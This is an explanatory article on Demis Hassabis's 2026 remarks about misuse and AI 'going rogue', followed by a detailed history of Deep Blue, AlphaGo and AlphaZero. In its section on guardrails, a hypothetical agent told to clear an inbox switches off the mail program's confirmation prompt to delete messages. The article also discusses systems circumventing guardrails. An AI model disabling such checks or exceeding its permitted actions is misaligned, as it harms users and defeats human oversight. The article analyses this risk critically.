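# Demis Hassabis on why AI might go rogue, and what chess taught him about machines that learn

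## The August 2026 video and what Hassabis says in it

On 28 August, the chess news site ChessBase (2026) published a 15-minute video in which Demis Hassabis says why he worries about artificial intelligence (AI) going rogue. Hassabis is a British computer scientist who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind. An AI system goes rogue when it acts against its makers' or users' instructions without a person directing it to. He also explains how computers came to beat the best human chess players, at first by following rules that people wrote and later by learning the game on their own. In his introduction to the video, Frederic Friedel, who co-founded ChessBase in 1986, urges readers to watch all of it but expects the chess to interest them most.

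### Where the video comes from

Hassabis's remarks in the August video were already some months old. The words ChessBase quotes almost exactly match parts of his interview with the video journalist Cleo Abram, *The Hardest Problem AI Ever Solved, with Google DeepMind CEO*, which runs a little over an hour. The August video's opening line, that there are two things to worry about, comes about 46 minutes into the interview. Hassabis discusses chess earlier, in two stretches between minutes 30 and 41. There he asks his listener to imagine a human grandmaster who could not learn tic-tac-toe, a criticism of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He also recalls the day he watched AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program, start the morning with random moves and play better than the world champion by dinner time. Friedel's post reverses the order of the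 interview, putting the worry before the chess.

It is not known who cut the hour-long interview to 15 minutes. ChessBase credits no editor and does not name Abram's interview as the source. No firm publication date for the full interview has turned up either. But when Abram brings up 10 March 2016, the day DeepMind's program AlphaGo startled the Go champion Lee Sedol with a move no expert expected, Hassabis replies that it was "almost exactly 10 years ago", so they recorded the interview in or around March 2026. The video appeared about five months later. By "today's systems" Hassabis therefore means those of early spring, though someone watching in late August would naturally think he meant August's.

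### Who Hassabis is, and what post he held

Hassabis, born in 1976, first became known as a chess player. At 13 he had a rating of 2300, which is master strength and, according to ChessBase's *The Demis I know*, was only 35 points behind Judit Polgár, who later became the strongest female player ever. At 17 he programmed *Theme Park*, a bestselling computer game about running an amusement park. He turned down a games company's job offer, reportedly worth a million dollars, to go to university, and later took a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces thought. In a published conversation (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he says he realized then that he worked best as a scientist does, forming hypotheses and testing them with experiments.

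He founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, as Gizmodo's *Google DeepMind Boss Demis Hassabis Steps Down From CEO Role* recounts. His pitch to investors, which he repeated this June in an interview for Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Google bought the company in 2014 for around $400 million. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. David Baker also shared the prize.

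Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind after the interview but before the video came out. Abram introduces him as its chief executive, which was correct in March. On 5 August, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) told staff that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He would also continue to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over the laboratory and the development of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. Friedel still calls Hassabis "head of Google AI research" in the introduction, although the short biography at the foot of the same post has the Alphabet title. Google's *Featured authors* list gives both new titles.

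Accounts differ on how much changed in practice. Peers, in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, thought the news meant little because Kavukcuoglu had already been running DeepMind day to day. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, placed it among setbacks at Google, whose next flagship model was months late and which had lost Jumper to the rival laboratory Anthropic. Hassabis gave staff a different reason, writing that artificial general intelligence (AGI) felt "close at hand" and that he wanted the time to influence what came next. He defined AGI in an interview with the podcast 20VC this spring as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind, according to a summary headed *Demis Hassabis*.

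### Two worries

In the full interview, Hassabis raises the worries while answering a question about governments. Abram had mentioned a DeepMind system that crushes human players at a real-time war game while its engineers cheer, and said that, not having built it, she wondered what would happen if the war were real. She then asked what Hassabis would want governments to do with AI if he could wave a magic wand. He named public health, education and energy grids, and said that AI had saved 30% of the energy Google used to cool its data centres. But he added that the same technologies are "dual-purpose", and turned to what could go wrong.

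Hassabis's first worry is "bad actors", from individuals to nation states, "repurposing these technologies that we're trying to build for good" for harmful ends. This is usually called misuse, because the harm comes from the person using the AI system, which may be working perfectly well. He adds that it may happen "inadvertently or intentionally", so he includes careless people as well as malicious ones. The good uses he lists are curing diseases and advancing materials science and energy. He gives no examples of harmful uses, but much of what helps a chemist design a medicine would also help a chemist design a poison.

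The second worry is "the AI itself going rogue or going off the rails", which could happen without anyone intending harm. Researchers trace this danger to misalignment, a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and the goals its developers intended, although Hassabis does not use the word in this conversation. The distinction matters in practice because a laboratory can fight misuse by checking who its customers are, refusing dangerous requests and closing accounts, but these measures help little when an honest customer makes a harmless request and the system does something else. According to notes on an interview posted as *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind The Podcast*, Hassabis made the same distinction in 2024 and said the two problems need different solutions.

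### Why agents, and what the guardrails must do

Hassabis says the arrival of agents has turned the second worry from a distant one into a near one. He defines agents as "systems that are capable of completing entire tasks on their own". A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next, but an agent asked to arrange a trip will search for flights, compare them, fill in the forms and pay, and its user may look only at the result. If it makes a mistake in the forms, it can go on to pay before anyone notices.

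"Of course, we want those", Hassabis tells Abram of AI agents, because they will be so useful as assistants. A year earlier he told Axios (2025) that powerful agents would be built for that reason. An agent is more useful the more it can work unsupervised, but that independence is also what worries him, so a company cannot simply remove the risk and keep the product. It has to limit the system while trying to make it more capable.

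He calls those limits guardrails. A guardrail can be a model's trained habit of refusing certain actions, or ordinary software outside the model that stops an agent from spending money without approval. Hassabis says the systems must do "exactly what they've been told to do", their goals must be specified clearly enough, and there must be "no way of them circumventing that or accidentally breaching those guardrails".

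These are separate demands, and a system can meet one while failing another. Suppose that someone tells an agent to clear a full inbox by morning. The agent might ignore the instruction and do something else, which is plain disobedience. It might delete every message, which satisfies the instruction as worded and is the fault of whoever worded it. Or it might find that the mail program asks for confirmation before each deletion, and switch the confirmation off. That last case could be deliberate, in the sense that the agent worked out that the prompt stood in its way, or it could be a side effect of some other change to the settings. Hassabis wants guardrails that rule out both. (The inbox is an illustration; he offers none himself.)

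He calls this an "incredibly hard technical challenge", and the only reason he gives is how powerful, smart and capable the systems will eventually get. He seems to mean that a guardrail has to hold against the system it contains, and a more capable successor may find a gap that the present model and the engineers who tested it missed. Taken literally, "no way" also sets a standard that testing alone could hardly meet, because a thousand trials without a breach show only that breaches are uncommon under the conditions of those trials. Hassabis does not say what kind of evidence would satisfy him.

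### When, and compared with what

Hassabis tentatively puts the risk a few years away, saying, "That's not today's systems, but maybe in the next two, three, four years". Counted from March 2026, that means spring 2028 to spring 2030. He calls the worry "medium term", then immediately corrects himself because three or four years is hardly medium term.

By the phrase about today's systems, Hassabis may mean that the AI of early 2026 does not go rogue at all, or that it sometimes does but is too weak for it to matter much. A single clear case would refute the first reading but not the second, which allows for many cases as long as the damage stays small. His later remarks fit the second reading better. At a summit in Dublin in October, according to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026), he said that current systems were not yet powerful enough to cause major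 damage, and that bigger incidents than this year's could come within a year or two if security did not catch up.

Abram also asked Hassabis which dangers people worry about too much and which too little. He thinks the two he had just described get too little attention from the average person and even from some of the experts and scientists in the field. He ranks misinformation and deepfakes (convincing fake images, recordings or videos of real people) lower, though he calls them "immediate term worries". He points to Google's SynthID system, which watermarks the pictures and video that the company's AI tools generate so that software can later recognise them as artificial. He would like every company that makes such tools to add something similar. The approach depends on their taking part, because a watermark only identifies the output of tools whose makers have added one.

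Hassabis ranks the problems by how much of society each would affect. Deepfakes seem to him a small issue compared with how to limit systems that approach AGI. Even if he is right about that, his ranking leaves out timing and likelihood. Deepfakes were already doing harm when he spoke, while his second worry was, by his own estimate, years away. He is comparing a large possible harm with a smaller but certain one, and a listener can't check that comparison without some idea of how likely the larger harm is.

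### The call for cooperation

Hassabis wants "a lot more research, a lot more effort" on guardrails and on finding out what AI systems can do as they near AGI. He says he would love to see countries cooperate on safety, along with the leading laboratories, universities and AI safety institutes (government bodies that some countries have set up to test advanced models). He does not say what the laboratories would share or who would require them to share it.

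Earlier in the conversation, Hassabis describes the very different path he once hoped for. The best scientists would have built AGI together, in an effort like CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries fund jointly, and would have understood each step before taking the next. He thinks this might have taken a decade or even two longer, and that people would meanwhile have enjoyed the benefits of narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which do only one job. But language turned out to be easier for machines than he and his colleagues had expected. After OpenAI's ChatGPT spread far faster than anyone foresaw, the companies fell into what he calls a "ferocious commercial pressure race", and the rivalry between the United States and China added to the pressure.

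Hassabis likes that the race speeds up progress and gives the public AI only three to six months behind what the laboratories have, which lets society adjust in small steps. He also argues that no company fully understands its systems until millions of people have tried them. That argument is sensible for a chatbot, whose mistakes are mostly embarrassing and can be corrected in the next version, but weaker for an agent that might get round its guardrails, because the public test could itself cause the harm the guardrails were meant to prevent. Hassabis does not address this problem. He describes himself as a scientist first but also a "pragmatic engineer" who has to deal with the world as he finds it. He was then chief executive of one of the companies in the race, so he was partly responsible for building the guardrails he was asking for.

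### What he leaves out

Hassabis gives little support for so serious a warning. He does not estimate the probability that an AI system will go rogue, either within four years or at any time. He does not explain how a system might come to pursue a goal its developers did not intend, or how it might get past a limit they had set. He also cites no example of a system that has done so, in a laboratory or outside one.

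The occasion partly explains this. The conversation lasts more than an hour and is mostly about science. Hassabis spends less than two minutes on the two worries when he first raises them, and about as long again when Abram returns to the subject. She had also told him that she wanted the interview to stay useful for ten years and would rather not discuss particular companies, which gave him little reason to list recent incidents. Still, a viewer who has only these remarks must rely largely on his authority to believe the danger is real.

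Hassabis does not connect chess with the danger of AI going rogue, although the video discusses them side by side. He presents AlphaZero, which became better than any human player in a day, as good news rather than a warning about losing control. He tells Abram that models like Gemini still lack AlphaZero's ability to search and plan, and that adding it could help scientists design new materials and better chips. It would also make those models more capable and more independent, the qualities he says make agents hard to keep within their guardrails.

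## Deep Blue and chess programs built from human knowledge, to 1997

Chess programs could search ahead long before AlphaZero. The most famous was Deep Blue, which IBM built to beat Garry Kasparov, world champion since 1985. It lost a six-game match to him in Philadelphia in February 1996 by 4–2, then won the rematch in New York in May 1997 by 3½–2½. No computer had ever beaten a reigning world champion in a match under tournament rules. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), three of its builders, attribute its success to a single-chip search engine, many chips working in parallel, extra search along some lines, a database of grandmasters' games and a complex evaluation function, which scores positions.

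The mathematician Claude Shannon had outlined the basic design in 1949, almost fifty years earlier, but many early programmers tried instead to imitate how people think about chess. In the late 1970s a program called Chess 4.5 did better by relying on speed and examining every move, and later machines mostly copied it. Progress was quick after that. In 1985 Kasparov played 32 chess computers at once and won every game, as he recalled in a 2017 conversation with Hassabis for Talks at Google.

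### Minimax and pruning, worked by hand

A chess program looks ahead by listing its own legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own answers to those, and so on, which produces a branching tree of possible games. Chess has far too many branches for a computer to follow each one to the end and see who won, so Shannon proposed stopping after a limited number of moves and estimating who stood better. Programs usually make the estimate in pawns, so +1 means the program is about a pawn ahead. They then work backwards through the tree, assuming each side picks its best move. This is called minimax, because the program takes the maximum of the scores at its own turns and the minimum at its opponent's.

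Suppose the program searches two moves deep. It has three possible moves, A, B and C, and the opponent has three replies to each. The scores below are invented and are from the program's point of view.

| Program's move | After reply 1 | After reply 2 | After reply 3 | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| B | +5 | −2 | not scored | −2 or lower |
| C | +4 | +2 | +3 | +2 |

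If the program plays A, the opponent will choose the reply that leaves it only +1, so A is worth +1. B starts well, with +5, but the second reply brings it down to −2, and the program can now abandon B without looking at the third. If that reply scored +9, the opponent would not play it. If it scored −9, B would be even worse. Either way B cannot beat A. C is worth +2, the lowest of its three scores, so the program plays C:

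max{min(3, 1, 2), at most −2, min(4, 2, 3)} = max{1, at most −2, 2} = 2

Skipping the last reply to B is an example of alpha-beta pruning. Pruning never changes the value minimax would give the position, and how much work it saves depends on the order in which the program looks at moves. If the program had started with C, and looked first at the opponent's best reply to A and to B, it would have scored five positions and skipped four. Feng-hsiung Hsu (1999), in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, says that with nearly ideal ordering a program can search about twice as deep as with minimax alone, while the worst ordering saves nothing. Deep Blue examined close to 40 billion positions for each move in 1997. By his reckoning, searching to the same depth without pruning could have taken up to 40 billion times as long.

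A fixed stopping point also causes errors. If the search ends just after a queen takes a pawn, the program counts the pawn but misses the recapture that wins the queen. Deep Blue therefore kept following captures and some checks past the normal limit until the position was quiet.

### The chips

Hsu designed the chips that did most of this work. Each was a complete chess machine that could generate moves, score positions and control its own search, and it searched 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. The 1997 Deep Blue had 480 of them, attached to 30 processors of an IBM supercomputer. Together the chips could in theory search about a billion positions a second, but their sustained speed was 200 million.

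In a typical Deep Blue search of twelve moves, counting each side's moves separately, one processor searched the first four. This produced about a thousand times as many positions, which all 30 processors divided among themselves and searched four moves deeper. The chips searched the last four. Ordinary software on the processors handled less than 1% of the positions but controlled two thirds of the depth, so the team could program it to look further where one side had few sensible choices. Deep Blue sometimes searched these lines to a depth of about 40 moves.

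IBM's own history of the machine, *Deep Blue*, attributes its strength to "brute force computing power". Hsu, who designed the machine, came to a less simple view. The 1996 match was level after four games, but according to Hsu, Kasparov then worked out the machine's weaknesses and won the last two easily. For the rematch, the team prioritized chess knowledge over speed.

### The knowledge

That knowledge went mainly into the evaluation function. The aim was to include every evaluation term found in chess books and add new ones for every known weakness of computers, according to the slides on the chip from Hot Chips, a conference for chip designers. Hsu told Dag Spicer (2005), in *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu*, that there were something like 3,000 terms. They covered features such as trapped pieces, pawn structure and rooks on the seventh rank. For an uncastled king, the chip scored its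 safety on the king's side, the queen's side and in the centre, then combined the three scores according to how easily the king could get to each area. Every term had a weight, a number that set how much it counted, which the engineers could change in software.

Grandmasters helped the Deep Blue team decide what to add. Joel Benjamin played the machine daily, taking back moves and trying others until he found one that it answered badly. Chess books advise putting a rook on an open file, a column with no pawns in the way. Benjamin pointed out that when the opponent cannot open a closed file, it is sometimes better to line up pieces on it and open it at the right moment. Hsu built a scoring bonus for this into the hardware. Deep Blue used the idea in the second game of the rematch, and Kasparov had to defend throughout. He lost, though Hsu says he could have drawn.

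For the first few moves of a game, the program could skip calculation and use its opening book, a stored table of positions and good moves to play in them.

### The 1997 match

Kasparov won the first game, lost the second and drew the next three. In the sixth, which lasted 19 moves, he let Deep Blue give up a knight for a pawn to attack his king. Other programs of the day played such positions badly because they hurried to win back material and let the attack go, but Deep Blue kept attacking. Hsu told Spicer that it gave king safety so much weight that it rated itself about a pawn ahead, although it was two pawns' worth of material behind.

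Kasparov has never thought the result proved that Deep Blue was the better player. In the Talks at Google conversation he said he had been objectively stronger, and Hassabis agreed. He complained that IBM had given him none of Deep Blue's games to study, had restarted the computer during play and had refused to show him the computer's logs when he became suspicious after game two. But he did not accuse IBM of cheating. He said it had kept to the letter of the contract and he should have read the small print. He thought he could have held off the machines for at most two or three more years. He considered his loss in the first game of the 1996 match the turning point, because a machine that could beat the champion in one game would eventually beat him in a match.

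### Where was the intelligence?

Hassabis was an undergraduate when he watched Deep Blue win, and it did not seem to him like "proper AI". He tells Abram that programmers and grandmasters had turned the grandmasters' knowledge into rules, which the machine "dumbly" executed while searching millions of positions. It could not play even tic-tac-toe, which is why he speaks of a grandmaster unable to learn that game. He places the intelligence in the people, who "solved the problem of chess and then implemented the solution".

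He also calls Deep Blue an expert system, but it wasn't one. An expert system stores specialists' knowledge as rules, usually in the form "if this, then that", and applies them to draw conclusions about a case. Deep Blue chose its moves by searching. In *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, the computer scientist Richard Korf (1997) wrote that the best game programs had little in common with expert systems. He was answering IBM, which had said on its website that Deep Blue used no artificial intelligence but gave expert systems some of the credit, citing the opening book. Korf objected that the book was a table of moves that contained no rules, and that the program needed it only at the start of a game. He thought that search guided by an evaluation function deserved to be called AI if anything did, since researchers had developed it in the 1950s largely to play games like chess.

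The label matters less than the claim that people had solved chess, which they plainly had not. The grandmasters on the project had ratings averaging in the high 2500s, against about 2815 for Kasparov. According to Hsu, they also lost by more than three to one to Deep Blue Jr., a smaller version that ran on a single workstation, so they could hardly have supplied all of the machine's skill. Much of that skill came from search. A program that knows only what each piece is worth will still find many pins and traps if it looks far enough ahead, because they end in a capture. Someone on Hassabis's side could reply that a pocket calculator also beats its designers at long division, and nobody calls it intelligent. That may be a good reason not to call Deep Blue intelligent, but it does not mean that the grandmasters could play chess as well as the machine did.

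Hassabis is more accurate when he says that the machine "didn't learn". The engineers did try automatic tuning, comparing its preferences with the moves that grandmasters had chosen and looking for terms that fitted badly. But Hsu told Spicer that the machine "wasn't doing much tuning by itself". The engineers mostly used the comparison for hints about what was wrong, then invented a new term or split an old one into several. They also adjusted weights between the games of the 1997 match. Hassabis's claim that "it was just given the answer" is too strong, because some of the guidance came from data, though the engineers certainly did most of the learning.

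Deep Blue could not play tic-tac-toe, because the rules of chess were wired into its chips and it could not acquire other rules unless someone built them in. Minimax, the search method it used, would play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and would not even need an evaluation function, since a computer can search the whole game to the end. Drew McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, agreed that this narrowness counted against the machine. He took breadth to be the essence of intelligence, and a program that can win a game of chess but cannot pick up a piece or talk about the game lacks it. He rejected the other common complaint, that Deep Blue merely searched "blindly". He argued that each neuron in a brain works just as blindly, and that any real explanation of intelligence will have to build it from parts that are not intelligent. He called Deep Blue "a little bit" intelligent.

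McDermott's answer seems about right. Tic-tac-toe is a fair test of general intelligence, which Hassabis wants to build, but a poor test of whether a system has any intelligence at all. Hassabis also applies the test inconsistently. In the same interview he praises AlphaFold, which, like Deep Blue, could not play tic-tac-toe. But AlphaFold learned from examples, so his real objection to Deep Blue is probably that it did not learn.

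The people one might expect to defend Deep Blue mostly agree with Hassabis. Hsu said his team knew they were "not building an intelligent machine", only one that did a single computation really well. He said that if the match had been held at the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001, Kasparov and the engineers would have run while Deep Blue sat there computing. Kasparov compared Deep Blue's intelligence to an alarm clock's. Hassabis had been more generous in October 2018, years before he spoke to Abram. In *Far from being just a game, chess has always been a part*, he called Deep Blue "groundbreaking", though he contrasted the thousands of handmade rules in such programs with the self-taught AlphaZero.

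### What people could read, and what they could not predict

Hassabis told Kasparov in 2017 that the programmers of a hand-built system have to understand a skill well enough to write it down. He said this was why such systems did badly at vision or riding a bicycle, which people do without knowing how. The same requirement made Deep Blue easy to inspect. Its engineers knew what each term in the evaluation function was for, and if the function undervalued something, they could find the weight and raise it. According to McDermott, chess masters could follow its logs too. He thought this was why IBM would not give them to Kasparov during the match, since that would have been like letting him bug the room where his opponent discussed strategy.

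The engineers could read Deep Blue's rules, but that did not let them predict its moves. Nobody could check 40 billion positions by hand, and if the engineers had known what Deep Blue would play, they would not have needed to build it. Kasparov made a related complaint about the restarts. He said that once IBM had restarted the computer, no one could reconstruct why it had chosen a particular move.

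Some of the surprises came from mistakes people had made in writing the program. Hsu observed that chess computers "optimize precisely what their programmers tell them to optimize" and, because they have no common sense, sometimes behave strangely as a result. Shortly before the rematch, the team raised all the king-safety weights because a tuning procedure suggested that king safety should count for more. They did not realize that the scores would hit a ceiling, above which the machine could no longer distinguish a very bad position for the king from an extremely bad one. Hsu traces an odd-looking decision in the first game to this mistake.

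Hassabis wants the goals of AI agents specified clearly, and few goals are clearer than winning at chess. But Deep Blue could rarely search to the end of the game, so it maximized a score that its engineers hoped would correlate with winning. When the highest-scoring move wasn't the best way to win, Deep Blue still played it. The engineers could correct the score by changing a number before the next game, and until then the machine could only choose chess moves.

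## AlphaGo and AlphaZero: learning by self-play, 2016 to 2018

Deep Blue's approach did not work for Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. A chess program can get a useful rough score just by counting pieces, but in Go every stone is worth the same, and a group's strength may depend on a fight that starts fifty moves later on the other side of the board. Hassabis gives Abram two reasons why Go is harder. The first is that it has 10^170 possible positions, more than there are atoms in the universe, which rules out brute force. Chess also has far too many positions to search to the end, so his second reason explains more. He says a chess master asked about a move will describe a calculation, while a Go master will say "it felt right", and a feeling like that is very hard to turn into part of a scoring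 formula.

### AlphaGo and Move 37

DeepMind built AlphaGo around neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that developers tune on examples instead of setting by hand. The 2015 version had two networks, according to *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017). The policy network assigned a probability to each possible move in a position. DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves of human experts, then refined it by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that makes moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. The value network estimated who would win from a given position, and learned from games that the policy network had played against itself.

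AlphaGo still searched ahead during a game, but the policy network steered the search towards promising moves. The program judged the positions it reached by combining the value network's estimate with the results of quick simulated games. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in Seoul.

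On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge. Hassabis says a Go teacher would slap a pupil's wrist for playing there so early in the game. Some of the professionals commentating live thought there had been a mistake. In his 2018 essay on chess, Hassabis writes that more than 100 moves later the stone turned out to be in the perfect place to decide the game. Lee had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), DeepMind's article on its later program, quotes him: "when I saw this move I changed my mind. Surely AlphaGo is creative."

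Hassabis tells Abram it was as if AlphaGo had put the stone there "presciently". That probably makes the move sound more mysterious than it was. AlphaGo needed only an estimate, learned from many games, that positions like this one tended to end in a win. It did not need to foresee the fight that the stone would settle. Still, the program had begun by imitating people, and it had now made a good move of a kind they had taught each other to avoid. Hassabis took the move as the signal that DeepMind was ready to turn to scientific problems such as protein structure.

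### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

Human games can also limit a program, because a network that copies experts may never get much better than they are. DeepMind therefore built AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves and learned only from self-play, or games against itself. It used one network instead of two and did not use the quick simulated games. According to Silver and colleagues, after 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten Lee, which DeepMind had trained for several months. After three days it beat that version by 100 games to 0, using four of Google's specialized chips, called TPUs, while its opponent used 48.

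The researchers also trained an identical network on human games to see how much human examples helped. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first day of training. Human beginners soon learn about ladders, simple capturing sequences that can run across the board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training.

AlphaZero extended the method to other games. In a preprint that December, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied it to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) published a fuller account in *Science* a year later, titled *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. Hassabis was an author of both papers. DeepMind gave the program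 the rules, a grid-shaped representation of the board and a few practical settings, such as a maximum game length, but no opening book, piece values or human games.

AlphaZero was general in a limited sense. DeepMind used the same algorithm for all three games but trained a separate network for each, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. The chess network could not play tic-tac-toe either, so it fails the test that Hassabis sets for Deep Blue. The training method passes, because DeepMind could have used it to train a network to play tic-tac-toe from the rules alone.

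### How AlphaZero picks a move

AlphaZero's network takes in a position and produces two things:

(p, v) = fθ(s)

Here s is the position and fθ is the network, with parameters θ. The output p is a list of probabilities, one for each move. The output v estimates the result for the player whose turn it is, on a scale from −1 (a loss) through 0 (a draw) to +1 (a win).

The network can choose moves on its own, but search makes it much stronger. Silver and colleagues gave their largest AlphaGo Zero network a rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it on the Elo scale, which chess players use. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 75% of the time.

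The search consists of many short simulations. Each one starts from the position on the board and follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that the search has not yet looked at. There the program runs the network once, then uses the resulting v to update its record of every move along the line. On the way down, it always takes the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where U(s, a) = c₁ × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

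Q(s, a) is the average result so far of the simulations that included move a from position s. P(s, a) is the probability the network initially gave the move. N(s, a) is the number of simulations that included it, and N(s) is the total for all moves from that position. The constant c₁ sets how much the search explores. Q therefore favours moves that have done well, while U favours moves that the network rated highly or that the search has hardly tried.

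Suppose, using invented numbers, that a position has three candidate moves, the search has run 100 simulations from it, and c₁ is 1. The square root of 100 is 10.

| Move | P | N | Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 59 | 0.20 | 0.50 × 10 / 60 = 0.083 | 0.283 |
| B | 0.30 | 32 | 0.10 | 0.30 × 10 / 33 = 0.091 | 0.191 |
| C | 0.20 | 9 | 0.15 | 0.20 × 10 / 10 = 0.200 | 0.350 |

The next simulation tries C. A has the better average and the network rated it higher, but C has had only nine tries and may be better than it looks. If this simulation runs into a strong reply, and the network values the new position at −0.85 for the program, C's average drops to (9 × 0.15 − 0.85) / 10 = 0.05, and its total drops to about 0.23. A's total is still about 0.28, so the following simulation goes back to A.

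Deep Blue's minimax would have set C's value from that one reply at once, whereas AlphaZero averages. The average still comes to reflect the strong reply, because the search picks the opponent's moves by the same rule from the opponent's side, so it tries that reply more and more often. In the preprint, Silver and colleagues argue that averaging suits a neural network, whose estimates contain errors. Errors in different directions tend to cancel in an average, while minimax passes the largest one up to the top of the tree.

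After its simulations, AlphaZero chooses a move based on how often it tried each one. In a match it plays the move it tried most. In training it picks at random, with each move's probability proportional to the number of times it was tried, and added noise makes it try moves it would otherwise ignore.

### How it learns from its own games

During training AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move. Suppose that in the example above they ended with 600 visits to A, 120 to B and 80 to C. As shares of the total, these are 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10. The network had guessed 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 before the search began. The shares are usually the better guide, because the search has looked at what happens next, so the program can use them to correct the network. Once the game is over, it also knows who won. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce a quantity called the loss:

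l = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c₂‖θ‖²

In the first term, z is the actual result of the game (−1, 0 or +1) and v is the result the network predicted from this position. In the second, πₐ is move a's share of the visits, pₐ is the probability the network gave it, and Σ means the sum over all moves. The third term is the sum of the squares of all the parameters, multiplied by a small constant c₂. It keeps the parameters from growing large, which makes the network less likely to memorize its examples.

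If the network predicted +0.1 and the program won, the first term would be (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. With the figures above, the second term is 0.86. It would fall to 0.73, its lowest possible value, if the network's probabilities matched the visits exactly. Each training step took 4,096 positions from recent games and moved the parameters slightly in the direction that lowered the loss. The improved network then guided the search in the next games, and that search produced better visit counts to learn from.

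### Hassabis's 17 versions

Hassabis describes the training to Abram as a series of generations. AlphaZero starts by playing 100,000 more or less random games against itself, and DeepMind uses them to train a slightly better second version. It then trains a third version on the second version's games, and so on. Each new version plays the old one to test whether it is significantly better. After 16 or 17 generations, he says, the program has gone from playing randomly to playing better than the world champion. ChessBase repeats his figures.

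AlphaGo Zero is the program that tested new versions against the old one. According to Silver and colleagues, the best player so far produced training games in batches of 25,000. After every 1,000 training steps, the newest network played 400 games against that player and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three-day run, or 196 batches, whereas seventeen batches of 100,000 would make only 1.7 million games.

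DeepMind dropped the test for AlphaZero. It kept a single network, updated it continually and always generated games with the latest parameters, so there was no sequence of 17 versions to count. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) retrained the program to study it for *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, and every 1,000 steps they refreshed the network that played the games. At that rate, the original chess run of 700,000 steps would have had 700 refreshes. In the preprint, Silver and colleagues reported 44 million chess training games, about 26 times what Hassabis's figures imply.

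He seems to have merged the two programs. He also tells Abram that AlphaZero's first test was to learn Go from scratch and beat AlphaGo, which AlphaGo Zero had already done. The 17 may come from an early run in which 17 versions passed the test, or he may have simplified for a general audience. In his 2018 essay, Hassabis wrote of "several million games", which is closer to the actual number. He is broadly right that the program creates its own examples and learns from them, but the numbers he gives Abram greatly understate how much training it needed.

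### Lunchtime, tea time and dinner time

Hassabis says that on the day he watched AlphaZero learn chess, he could "still just about compete" with it at lunchtime. By tea time it was better than all grandmasters, and by dinner it had passed the world champion.

The published run was faster. It lasted nine hours, and AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, after four hours. Stockfish was already far stronger than any human player, so if the run had started at nine in the morning, Hassabis would have had no chance against AlphaZero by one in the afternoon.

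Work by McGrath and colleagues gives some idea of when Hassabis might have had a competitive game. They asked Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007, to compare versions of AlphaZero from different points in its training. After 16,000 steps, it valued the pieces only crudely. The version at 32,000 steps valued them well and won all 100 games against the earlier one. Between 32,000 and 128,000 steps, AlphaZero improved mainly at judging attacks on the king. At the speed of the original run, 32,000 steps would take about 25 minutes and 128,000 about an hour and forty minutes, so a player of Hassabis's strength would probably have needed to play before mid-morning. He may have watched a different run on fewer chips, and he is correct on his main point, that AlphaZero went from random moves to superhuman chess in less than a day.

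But fitting the training into a day took a lot of computing power. DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to play the training games and a few dozen newer ones to adjust the network. Together they got through about 1,360 games a second. One of the 5,000 chips working alone would have needed about five years. Chess was also the quickest of the three games to learn. Go took 13 days, according to the *Science* paper by Silver and colleagues.

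### The matches against Stockfish

DeepMind announced AlphaZero in December 2017 with the results of a 100-game match against Stockfish. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It searched about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish searched 70 million.

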